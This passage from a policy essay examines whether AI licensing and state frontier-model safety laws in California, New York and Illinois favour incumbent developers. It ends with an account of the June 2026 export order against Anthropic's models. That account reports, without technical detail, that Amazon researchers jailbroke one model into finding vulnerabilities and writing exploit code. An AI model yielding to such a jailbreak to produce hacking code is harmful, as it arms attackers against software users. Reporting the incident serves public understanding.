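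Anderljung and colleagues foresaw much of the criticism, writing that licensing "could have the effect of centralizing power with the companies licensed". Their remedies included powers to stop abuses of market dominance, public support for wide access to low-risk systems, and subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. They suggested limiting regulatory capture through independent experts, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and waiting periods before regulators could join companies they had regulated. They also wanted detailed advice from academics and civil society before anyone implemented the plan.

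These are sensible protections, but the paper gives them only a few lines each, and a legislature could easily create the licence and leave them out. The paper also warns that rushed regulation could write immature ideas into law, yet concludes that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action". Most of the immediate action it recommends is preparation, such as developing standards and tests and hiring experts, but a politician in a hurry could quote the conclusion without these qualifications.

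### The fear of a toothless licence

Researchers who study the present harms of AI were already angry about the pause letter. The letter's first citation was to a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the costs and biases of large language models. Four of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on 31 March through DAIR, Gebru's research institute. The summary of their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* begins, "The harms from so-called AI are real and present".

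The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In the passages PC Gamer quotes, they list the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", synthetic media, and "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people". They rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever the companies build, and called the race towards larger models "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and working conditions.

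Mitchell said the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Bender argued that predictions of doom help AI companies by making them seem more powerful than they are, according to Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* argues similarly and adds that a pause would do nothing about products already in use.

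This differs from the worry about barriers to entry because these critics expected talk of future catastrophe to give the companies influence and postpone rules that would cost them money now. These critics, too, wanted rules quickly. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* says government must "urgently" adopt rules that protect people from present harms.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said that the pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". After the Senate hearing she made the same objection to licensing. She feared "some sort of superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies would get a licence and carry on as before without having to "face any real liability when these systems go wrong". In remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, she said that executives "position accountability right out into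 the future" by talking about AI that does not yet exist.

One reply is that many of the people who gave the warnings had no AI company to protect. Bengio and Russell were academics. So was Hinton, though he had also worked part-time at Google until shortly before he signed the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute and the youth campaign group Encode Justice, neither of which sells models, called for AI licensing in a joint letter in October 2023. Their support makes it hard to believe that incumbents invented the fear to win a rule. But it does not show that licensing is a good rule, and Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists predicts that some campaigners will be sincere.

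Another reply is that governments can deal with both kinds of harm. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the risks of existing systems "should be urgently addressed" and that most of the standards they proposed would also suit existing models. According to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, by November 2023 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thought the quarrel was fading because people worried about extinction needed allies among those worried about immediate harms.

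West's point about liability is harder to answer. Altman told the Senate that companies should have clear responsibility for harm. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether someone harmed by OpenAI's product could sue the company, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise. A government could combine licences with liability, but Congress would have to write both into law and fund an agency able to refuse a licence. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, told the witnesses that "you guys will run circles around" new agencies that lack scientific expertise and money.

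### What approval regulation needs

Marcus and others proposed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model because it can keep a drug off the market. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined what makes that system work. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. A duty to publish test results does not qualify, because the regulator cannot refuse permission, and neither does a licence granted for filling in a form, because it requires no tests. Under approval regulation, companies test more and follow the regulator's methods because they need its permission.

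Such a system depends on several conditions that the drug industry largely meets.

| What the regulator needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product | A particular molecule | A model that its developer updates and other companies adapt |
| Known developers | Patents and trial registration reveal them | Training is spread over several organisations, and some models are only for internal use |
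| Ways to measure the risk | Known side effects, with established statistics | Dangers that nobody may have identified, with no reliable probabilities |
| Knowledge of each test | Hospitals, funders and the FDA all know about a trial | A company can test a model privately |

The table's AI column applies Carpenter and Ezell's conditions to the problems they identify: an ill-defined product, deep uncertainty about harm, dangers that can spread, and work divided among many organisations. They conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would fit AI poorly, and recommend that governments first learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and improve the tests. They take no position on whether approval regulation is efficient, even for drugs.

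Their analysis also helps explain how licensing could favour incumbents. Most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments beforehand, and very little from the agency's decision. A drug company with many future products has a strong reason to behave well towards the regulator, because a good reputation can improve the chance of approval and shorten the wait. This encourages safety, but it also favours a company that applies every few months over a first-time applicant. An incumbent could therefore win approval faster than a challenger without any corruption or lobbying.

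Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval regulation may work only when fairly few companies dominate the industry, though they say nobody has proved this. A regulator can watch a few large companies more easily than thousands of small ones, which is close to what Altman told Booker. If they are right, an approval agency would have some reason to accept concentration, and the competition powers that Anderljung and colleagues recommended would be essential.

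### The fear of a closed frontier

While West worried that licensing would be too weak, supporters of open models worried that it would be strong enough to outlaw those models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) gives the most detailed version of their argument. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, began the essay as a critical review of the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, who thank him in their paper.

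Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. If regulators insist on such a guarantee, developers cannot give the model to the public and can only offer a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still study the full model, retrain it and use it to build a better one, so their advantage grows. If AI becomes extremely powerful, a few companies and the officials who license them will hold more power than any democracy should allow.

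Everyone else will then try to get the same access. Wealthy companies and governments can train their own models, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million at the time. Others can steal one, since a model is only a file of numbers. To stop them, governments would have to monitor computer chips everywhere, including in people's homes. Howard concludes that the rules would exclude law-abiding challengers without stopping thieves or states. He would regulate dangerous uses instead, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and hold people liable for misuse.

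The first step in Howard's argument is the weakest. Anderljung and colleagues ask developers to look for severe dangers and decide how to release a model based on what they find, not to guarantee that it can never cause harm. A model with no severe risk would face no extra restrictions. Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But he also describes how easily people can copy and steal models, which is a good reason to care about security during development.

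His argument is much stronger for a model that turns out to be dangerous. A company can add filters to a service and watch for abuse, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. An open developer therefore cannot meet the same standard, even with an identical model. Altman's promise to spare open-source developers applied only below the threshold, so licensing would still have prevented them from competing at the frontier by publishing models judged too dangerous for open release. Whether that is a flaw in the rule or its purpose depends on how dangerous those models would be.

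The exemption below the threshold may also shrink. Falling costs, discussed earlier, are one reason. In addition, Altman told the Senate that a computing threshold might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. Lowering it would require licenses from some of the small developers that the exemption was supposed to protect.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had reached conclusions similar to Howard's in a June 2023 essay, "Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks". Howard repeats their list of five dangers in a world where only a handful of companies can build the best models. Two come from what they call monoculture, in which many products depend on the same model. Those products share its security flaws, and people may meet the same mistaken decision everywhere. The third and fourth are that a few companies would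 set the limits of acceptable speech and influence public attitudes. The fifth is regulatory capture. All five could arise from concentration without licensing, so they count against a licence only to the extent that it makes the market more concentrated than it would otherwise be.

The feasibility objection depends on how expensive frontier models remain. Altman thought America's influence over the supply of advanced chips could make even international standards workable. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their plan relies partly on powerful models continuing to need large resources. If millions of people could build such models, Anderljung and colleagues would put more effort into controlling how the models are used and defending against attacks, an approach close to Howard's.

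The dispute became more personal in October 2023, just before an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Meta's Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. Ng said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Both men signed the Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published on 31 October. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and harm competition.

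The accusers had interests too. Meta, itself an incumbent, was releasing its models openly and stood to lose from restrictions on open weights. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Platformer cites Steven Sinofsky, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, among the critics of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Anyone who rejects Altman's warning because OpenAI might profit from it should also reject LeCun's reassurance, since Meta might profit from that.

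A warning can be true even if the person who gives it would profit from the response, as when a smoke alarm company warns about house fires. Self-interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, and to examine the proposed rule more closely than the warning. In this case the warning had independent support, but some of the details of the licence came from employees of the companies that would need one.

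Howard answered the warning with "We have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. Progress since then has made that figure very hard to defend. He also argued for patience on the grounds that people learn more about a technology by waiting. That argument has held up better, although it assumes there will be time to respond after the first serious harm.

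### No licence

Congress did not pass a licensing law. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed a framework in 2023 that included a form of licensing, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made another proposal in 2024. Carpenter and Ezell cite both. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from the leading companies, and Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report test results but not to wait for approval. Proposals to let the government block a release did not return until 2026.

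Altman had changed his emphasis by then. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 on winning the AI race with China, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow America down, according to Fortune (2025). He had raised a similar concern in 2023, when he listed losing ground to China among the dangers of a new agency, but now it was his main message. A company that had counted on licensing to keep out competitors would have had good reason to keep asking for it.

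This episode therefore created no new legal barrier for challengers, who still did not need permission to train or publish a model. The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. This does not refute Howard, because nobody put the rule he feared into effect.

Incumbents did gain influence. Altman became a trusted adviser to senators who normally attacked technology executives, and OpenAI's researchers helped define the terms governments used to discuss frontier models. OpenAI also avoided the costs of a licence. The debate may also have helped companies by taking time from rules on present harms, as West would argue, but Congress had been failing to pass such rules long before anyone proposed to license AI. At the 2023 hearing, Coons reminded his colleagues that they had failed to pass a data privacy law even when the industry asked for one.

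## State safety laws that exempt smaller developers: California and New York

In February 2024, with no federal law expected soon, state senator Scott Wiener introduced a California bill, SB 1047, that would have put binding safety duties on developers of frontier models. Opponents said it would hurt startups and open-weight models, and supporters said it would exempt nearly all of them. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

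### What SB 1047 would have required

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) gives the bill's final text, which covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, could also come under the bill, but only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. A startup that spent $1 million adapting a covered model would have had no duties as a developer. *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's account by Zvi, presents this exemption as the one thing everybody should know about the bill.

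The bill would have required a covered developer, before training, to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and incident reports within 72 hours. Large cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

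The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, calls the shutdown duty one of the bill's most controversial provisions. A duty to shut down every copy of a model would have effectively banned publishing its weights, since nobody can recall weights once they are published. The final text applied the duty only to models and copies that the developer controls, so it didn't cover a published copy running on someone else's computer.

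Liability was a bigger problem for open developers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the penalties could reach $10 million and then $30 million, with damages on top. Developers also had to take reasonable care that copies and modified versions did not cause critical harm, and to account in their tests for what might happen if someone removed the safeguards. As with licensing, this standard would have been harder to meet for a company that had published its weights than for one that only sold access.

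The drafting was confusing on this point. Read literally, the definition of a modified version excluded any copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which would be almost all fine-tuned copies. Yet the testing duties plainly covered later fine-tuning.

Courts would also have compared a developer's protocol with those of companies whose models were similarly powerful. A challenger that had just reached the frontier might therefore have had to match practices the incumbents had chosen. Other provisions favoured challengers. The bill reserved a seat for the open-source community on the board that would approve changes to the thresholds. It also provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the state funded it.

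The threat to open models was mostly in the future. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model in 2024, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold.

### Most incumbents opposed it

Fifteen months after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047. It wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, citing national security and competition with China. It also repeated a congresswoman's warning that companies might leave California or "simply not release models" there. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right. OpenAI objected to state officials overseeing weapons risks, but it did not argue that any particular duty was unworkable.

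Nidumolu reported for Reuters that Google and Meta had also sent Wiener letters expressing concerns. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill.

In July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators made a long list of changes. After they made many of those changes, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it was not certain.

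| Person or organisation | Position on SB 1047 | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal rules; cited China and national security |
| Google | Expressed concerns | Set out in a letter to Wiener |
| Meta | Expressed concerns | Said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development |
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | Wanted less enforcement before any harm occurred |
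| Elon Musk (xAI) | Supported | Called it a tough call but favoured regulating AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Feared harm to startups and open models |
| Academics | Divided | Yoshua Bengio supported it; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it |
| Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI | Expressed concerns | Effects on open-source developers |

These positions are hard to reconcile with the idea that the incumbents planned to use SB 1047 to shut out competitors. The bill would have imposed costs on the incumbents and on almost no one else. Musk backed the bill, which would soon have covered his own company, since CSIS lists xAI's next model, Grok 3, above the computing threshold.

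But opposition to this bill is weak evidence of what other laws the same companies might want. An industry that behaves as Stigler described could oppose this bill and still support one that limited entry or benefited it in some other way.

In 2026 OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444. The bill would protect developers of frontier models from liability for catastrophes, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, Fortune (2026) reported. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify through an agreement with a federal agency, which is easier to get for a company with staff in Washington. A small company whose model was not at the frontier would apparently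 get no such protection, so the threshold in this bill would reserve a benefit for the largest developers. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

### What Anthropic asked for

The changes to SB 1047 are better evidence of influence than the statements for and against it. In its July letter, Anthropic proposed dropping the planned Frontier Model Division, a state agency that would have written safety guidance. It argued that an agency with such wide latitude might harm startups and independent developers as well as frontier labs. Anthropic also wanted the state to sue mainly after a catastrophe and to have little power to act beforehand.

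The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reports that on 15 August the committee passed the bill with significant amendments that responded to Anthropic and others. The amendments removed the new agency and greatly narrowed enforcement before harm occurs. Some of Anthropic's other requests failed. The bill kept both the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and the duty on cloud companies to identify customers.

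Two of Anthropic's requests bear on competition. It asked for a clear fine-tuning threshold of at least $10 million, so that the bill would cover only companies with large resources. The final text has a $10 million threshold, which protects small firms. Anthropic also asked legislators to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, saying that the section had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and might have unintended effects on the market. The final text has no such section, though uniform prices might have helped challengers that rent their computing power.

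Anthropic made a safety-based case for urgency, telling Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years and that Congress probably would not act in time. It also warned that rapid change was a reason not to write detailed rules too early, and it recommended rules that could adapt. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained about the bill's speed, saying she had not expected it to move quickly. By then it had been before the legislature for exactly six months.

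In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, Newsom said that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be equally or more dangerous. This is the main safety objection to exempting small developers. If he was right, a state that wants to protect people from dangerous small models has to narrow the exemption for small companies.

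### What became law

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and emphasised transparency. Wiener then wrote the report's findings into another bill, SB 53, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Under this law, the state does not decide whether the framework is good enough and cannot block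 a release.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now imposes much the same duties as California's law, and Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

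| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with main duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Registration and fee for large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

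The two thresholds create three groups of developers. Those below 10²⁶ operations have no duties under these laws, whatever their revenue. Those above it with revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that in California they must still publish a transparency report, a short list of facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public, but the civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers, those above both thresholds.

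Fixed computing thresholds cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. The revenue test partly solves this problem, because a company that passes 10²⁶ operations owes the full duties only once it also has $500 million in revenue. For a company that size, even the highest guess mentioned earlier for the cost of a federal reporting rule is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. But a lab with billions of dollars from investors and few sales is exempt from the full duties. New York's original bill would have covered such a lab because it counted spending on computing.

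The state laws may cover few models so far. CSIS found that in May 2026, Epoch AI's database listed three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. This is probably an undercount, because companies often keep training figures secret. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover about 15 more.

California can't adjust its thresholds quickly. From 2027 a state department must recommend changes every year, but the legislature has to enact them. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the computing thresholds by regulation.

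### Lobbying mostly removed duties from large developers

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a much stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly independent audits, protected whistleblowers, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger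 rules. Hochul's stated reason, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

The compromise removed the release ban, the audits and the whistleblower section, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The release ban and the audits had applied only to large developers, so removing them mainly benefited companies already at or near the frontier. But it gave those companies no advantage over small competitors that had been exempt all along.

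Another deletion helped companies trying to catch up. The New York State Senate's original text also counted some models made by distillation as frontier models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. CSIS links this clause to concern about DeepSeek. The original text covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so the clause affected well-funded challengers more than startups.

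New York also requires something like a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must file a statement about its ownership and contacts and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is not approval regulation by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because the developer doesn't have to pass a test. But the regulator can write further rules, including new reporting duties. New York's universities are exempt when they do academic research.

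California legislators also removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before the final vote. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had earlier delayed the requirement until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow. SB 53 has the 15-day reporting deadline that Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not always resist audits. Both publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires them, while trade groups warned about its effects on open-source work, Particle News reports. A sceptic could say that both companies already had much of what the law requires. SB 53 states that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, which fits Karpf's complaint that Anthropic wants to impose its own practices on everyone. But these laws exempt smaller developers, so a challenger with $50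 million in revenue does not need an auditor in Illinois. Once it qualifies as a large frontier developer, it has 90 days before the audit duty begins, which gives an advantage to incumbents with established safety teams.

CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed and that milder ones resembling industry practice became law. This is good evidence that industry influenced the rules, but it does little to show entrenchment, because the large companies mostly won freedom from duties that never applied to their smaller competitors.

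### Can small firms still get open weights?

Exempting small firms does not answer the earlier objection that a law can cut off their supply of open weights by making it too risky for larger developers to publish them.

SB 1047 was vulnerable to this objection. A developer above the threshold that released its model openly would have faced penalties and damages if it failed to take reasonable care and someone used the model to cause a catastrophe. A cautious company could have sold access to its model instead of releasing it openly.

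The enacted laws give it much less reason to do so. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so an open developer must publish the same reports as a closed one. Neither California nor New York requires the open developer to control the copies afterwards or creates new liability for what other people do with them. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased" weights, which excludes published ones. An open developer may not know much about an incident involving a copy that someone else has altered. Under Hochul's memorandum, its report may describe the limits of its knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

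Small firms that fine-tune someone else's frontier model also appear to be exempt. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A startup that adds a little training to a published model has not done that. The Illinois law is less explicit, and Cooley advises any company that materially modifies frontier models to check whether it is covered. Checking takes a small firm time or money even if the law turns out not to cover it.

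A large open developer's own framework could still restrict what it releases. If it promises to keep safeguards on any model above a certain level of danger, it can't publish the weights of such a model without breaking or changing that promise. The law lets it change the framework, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This might discourage some releases, though mainly of models the developer itself considers dangerous.

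The objection therefore has little force against California's and New York's current laws. It could regain force if a legislature kept the thresholds and added heavier duties. This is a realistic possibility, since New York's legislature voted in 2025 to ban unreasonably risky releases.

### The first year, and whether time explains the exemptions

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but official evidence on how it works is not yet available. California must publish anonymised summaries of safety incidents starting in January 2027, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. Lawyers do not seem to expect the developer departures that opponents of SB 1047 predicted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a de facto national standard, on the assumption that developers will keep operating in those states. However, the White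 House wants Congress to override such laws.

In the first months after SB 53 took effect, the best open-weight models stayed close behind the best closed ones. This is weak evidence that the law did little harm, because open-weight developers such as Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller than the companies legislators meant the full duties to cover.

None of these was an emergency measure. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The RAISE Act reached its final form nine months after the legislature first passed it, according to the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

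Time to negotiate probably explains some of the finer adjustments to the thresholds, but not why the laws have thresholds at all. The final SB 1047 included a $10 million line for fine-tuning after a summer of objections, and New York replaced its spending test with California's revenue test during negotiations. A deadline of a few days would have left little chance for either change. CSIS traces the threshold of 10²⁶ operations itself to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which needed no vote in Congress.

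Even so, a long process did not always include a long public debate. The California Senate passed SB 53 in May 2025, Wiener added its main duties in July, and the Assembly voted on 12 September. Hochul and Bores settled most of RAISE between themselves before lawmakers introduced the new text. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced everything after the opening clause of an existing bill. A separate bill with the same name had gone back to the Senate's assignments committee in May (Illinois General Assembly, *AI Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

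Politics may explain the exemptions better than the speed of lawmaking does. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and SB 1047 had shown how much opposition a bill can attract when startups believe it will hurt them. A sponsor gives up little by exempting small firms, since regulators mostly want to watch a few large companies anyway. The sponsor of a hurried bill has the same reason to exempt them, provided that someone speaks for them before the text is final.

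## Emergency powers: the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

A president can regulate AI faster than any legislature if an existing law seems to allow it. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to secure military supplies for the Korean War. The order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³.

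Republicans in Congress and free-market groups objected that Biden was using a law about wartime production to regulate software without a vote. Few companies had much at stake, since no publicly known model had passed 10²⁶ operations and the Commerce Department later expected at most 15 companies to report. Although the administration bypassed Congress, it did consult the industry by publishing the department's detailed reporting rule as a draft for public comment. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final. The order could have taken up some of a challenger's staff time, but it couldn't keep anyone's model off the market.

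In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to take two models off the market within hours.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said the government had known about the launch in advance and had not objected.

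Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day and added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to want the model withdrawn.

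The White House and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. White House officials said they spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but gave no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

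The letter gave no specific security reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, who defended the order, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak revealed nothing unusual, and later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked questions that software defenders normally ask.

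Officials may have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. Anthropic had told officials that it was giving about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic could address concerns about jailbreaks with better safeguards, but it would need a stricter access list to address concerns about Mythos's customers. Without published reasons, nobody outside the government could tell which problem Anthropic had to solve.

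### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day, after being unavailable for 18 days. It had been available for three days before the order.

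According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic promised in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for current and future models, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests.

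Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government because Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named the same office as the one that does such evaluations.

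In his letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the order, but its description of the letter fits the other accounts.

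### Export licensing applied to a model

American export rules let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. They also treat giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had never used one to block every foreign national's access to an AI model.

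The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the second covers items that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the second ground in the models' reported hacking abilities, but says nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for foreigners everywhere.

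The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the technology. The Commerce Department itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

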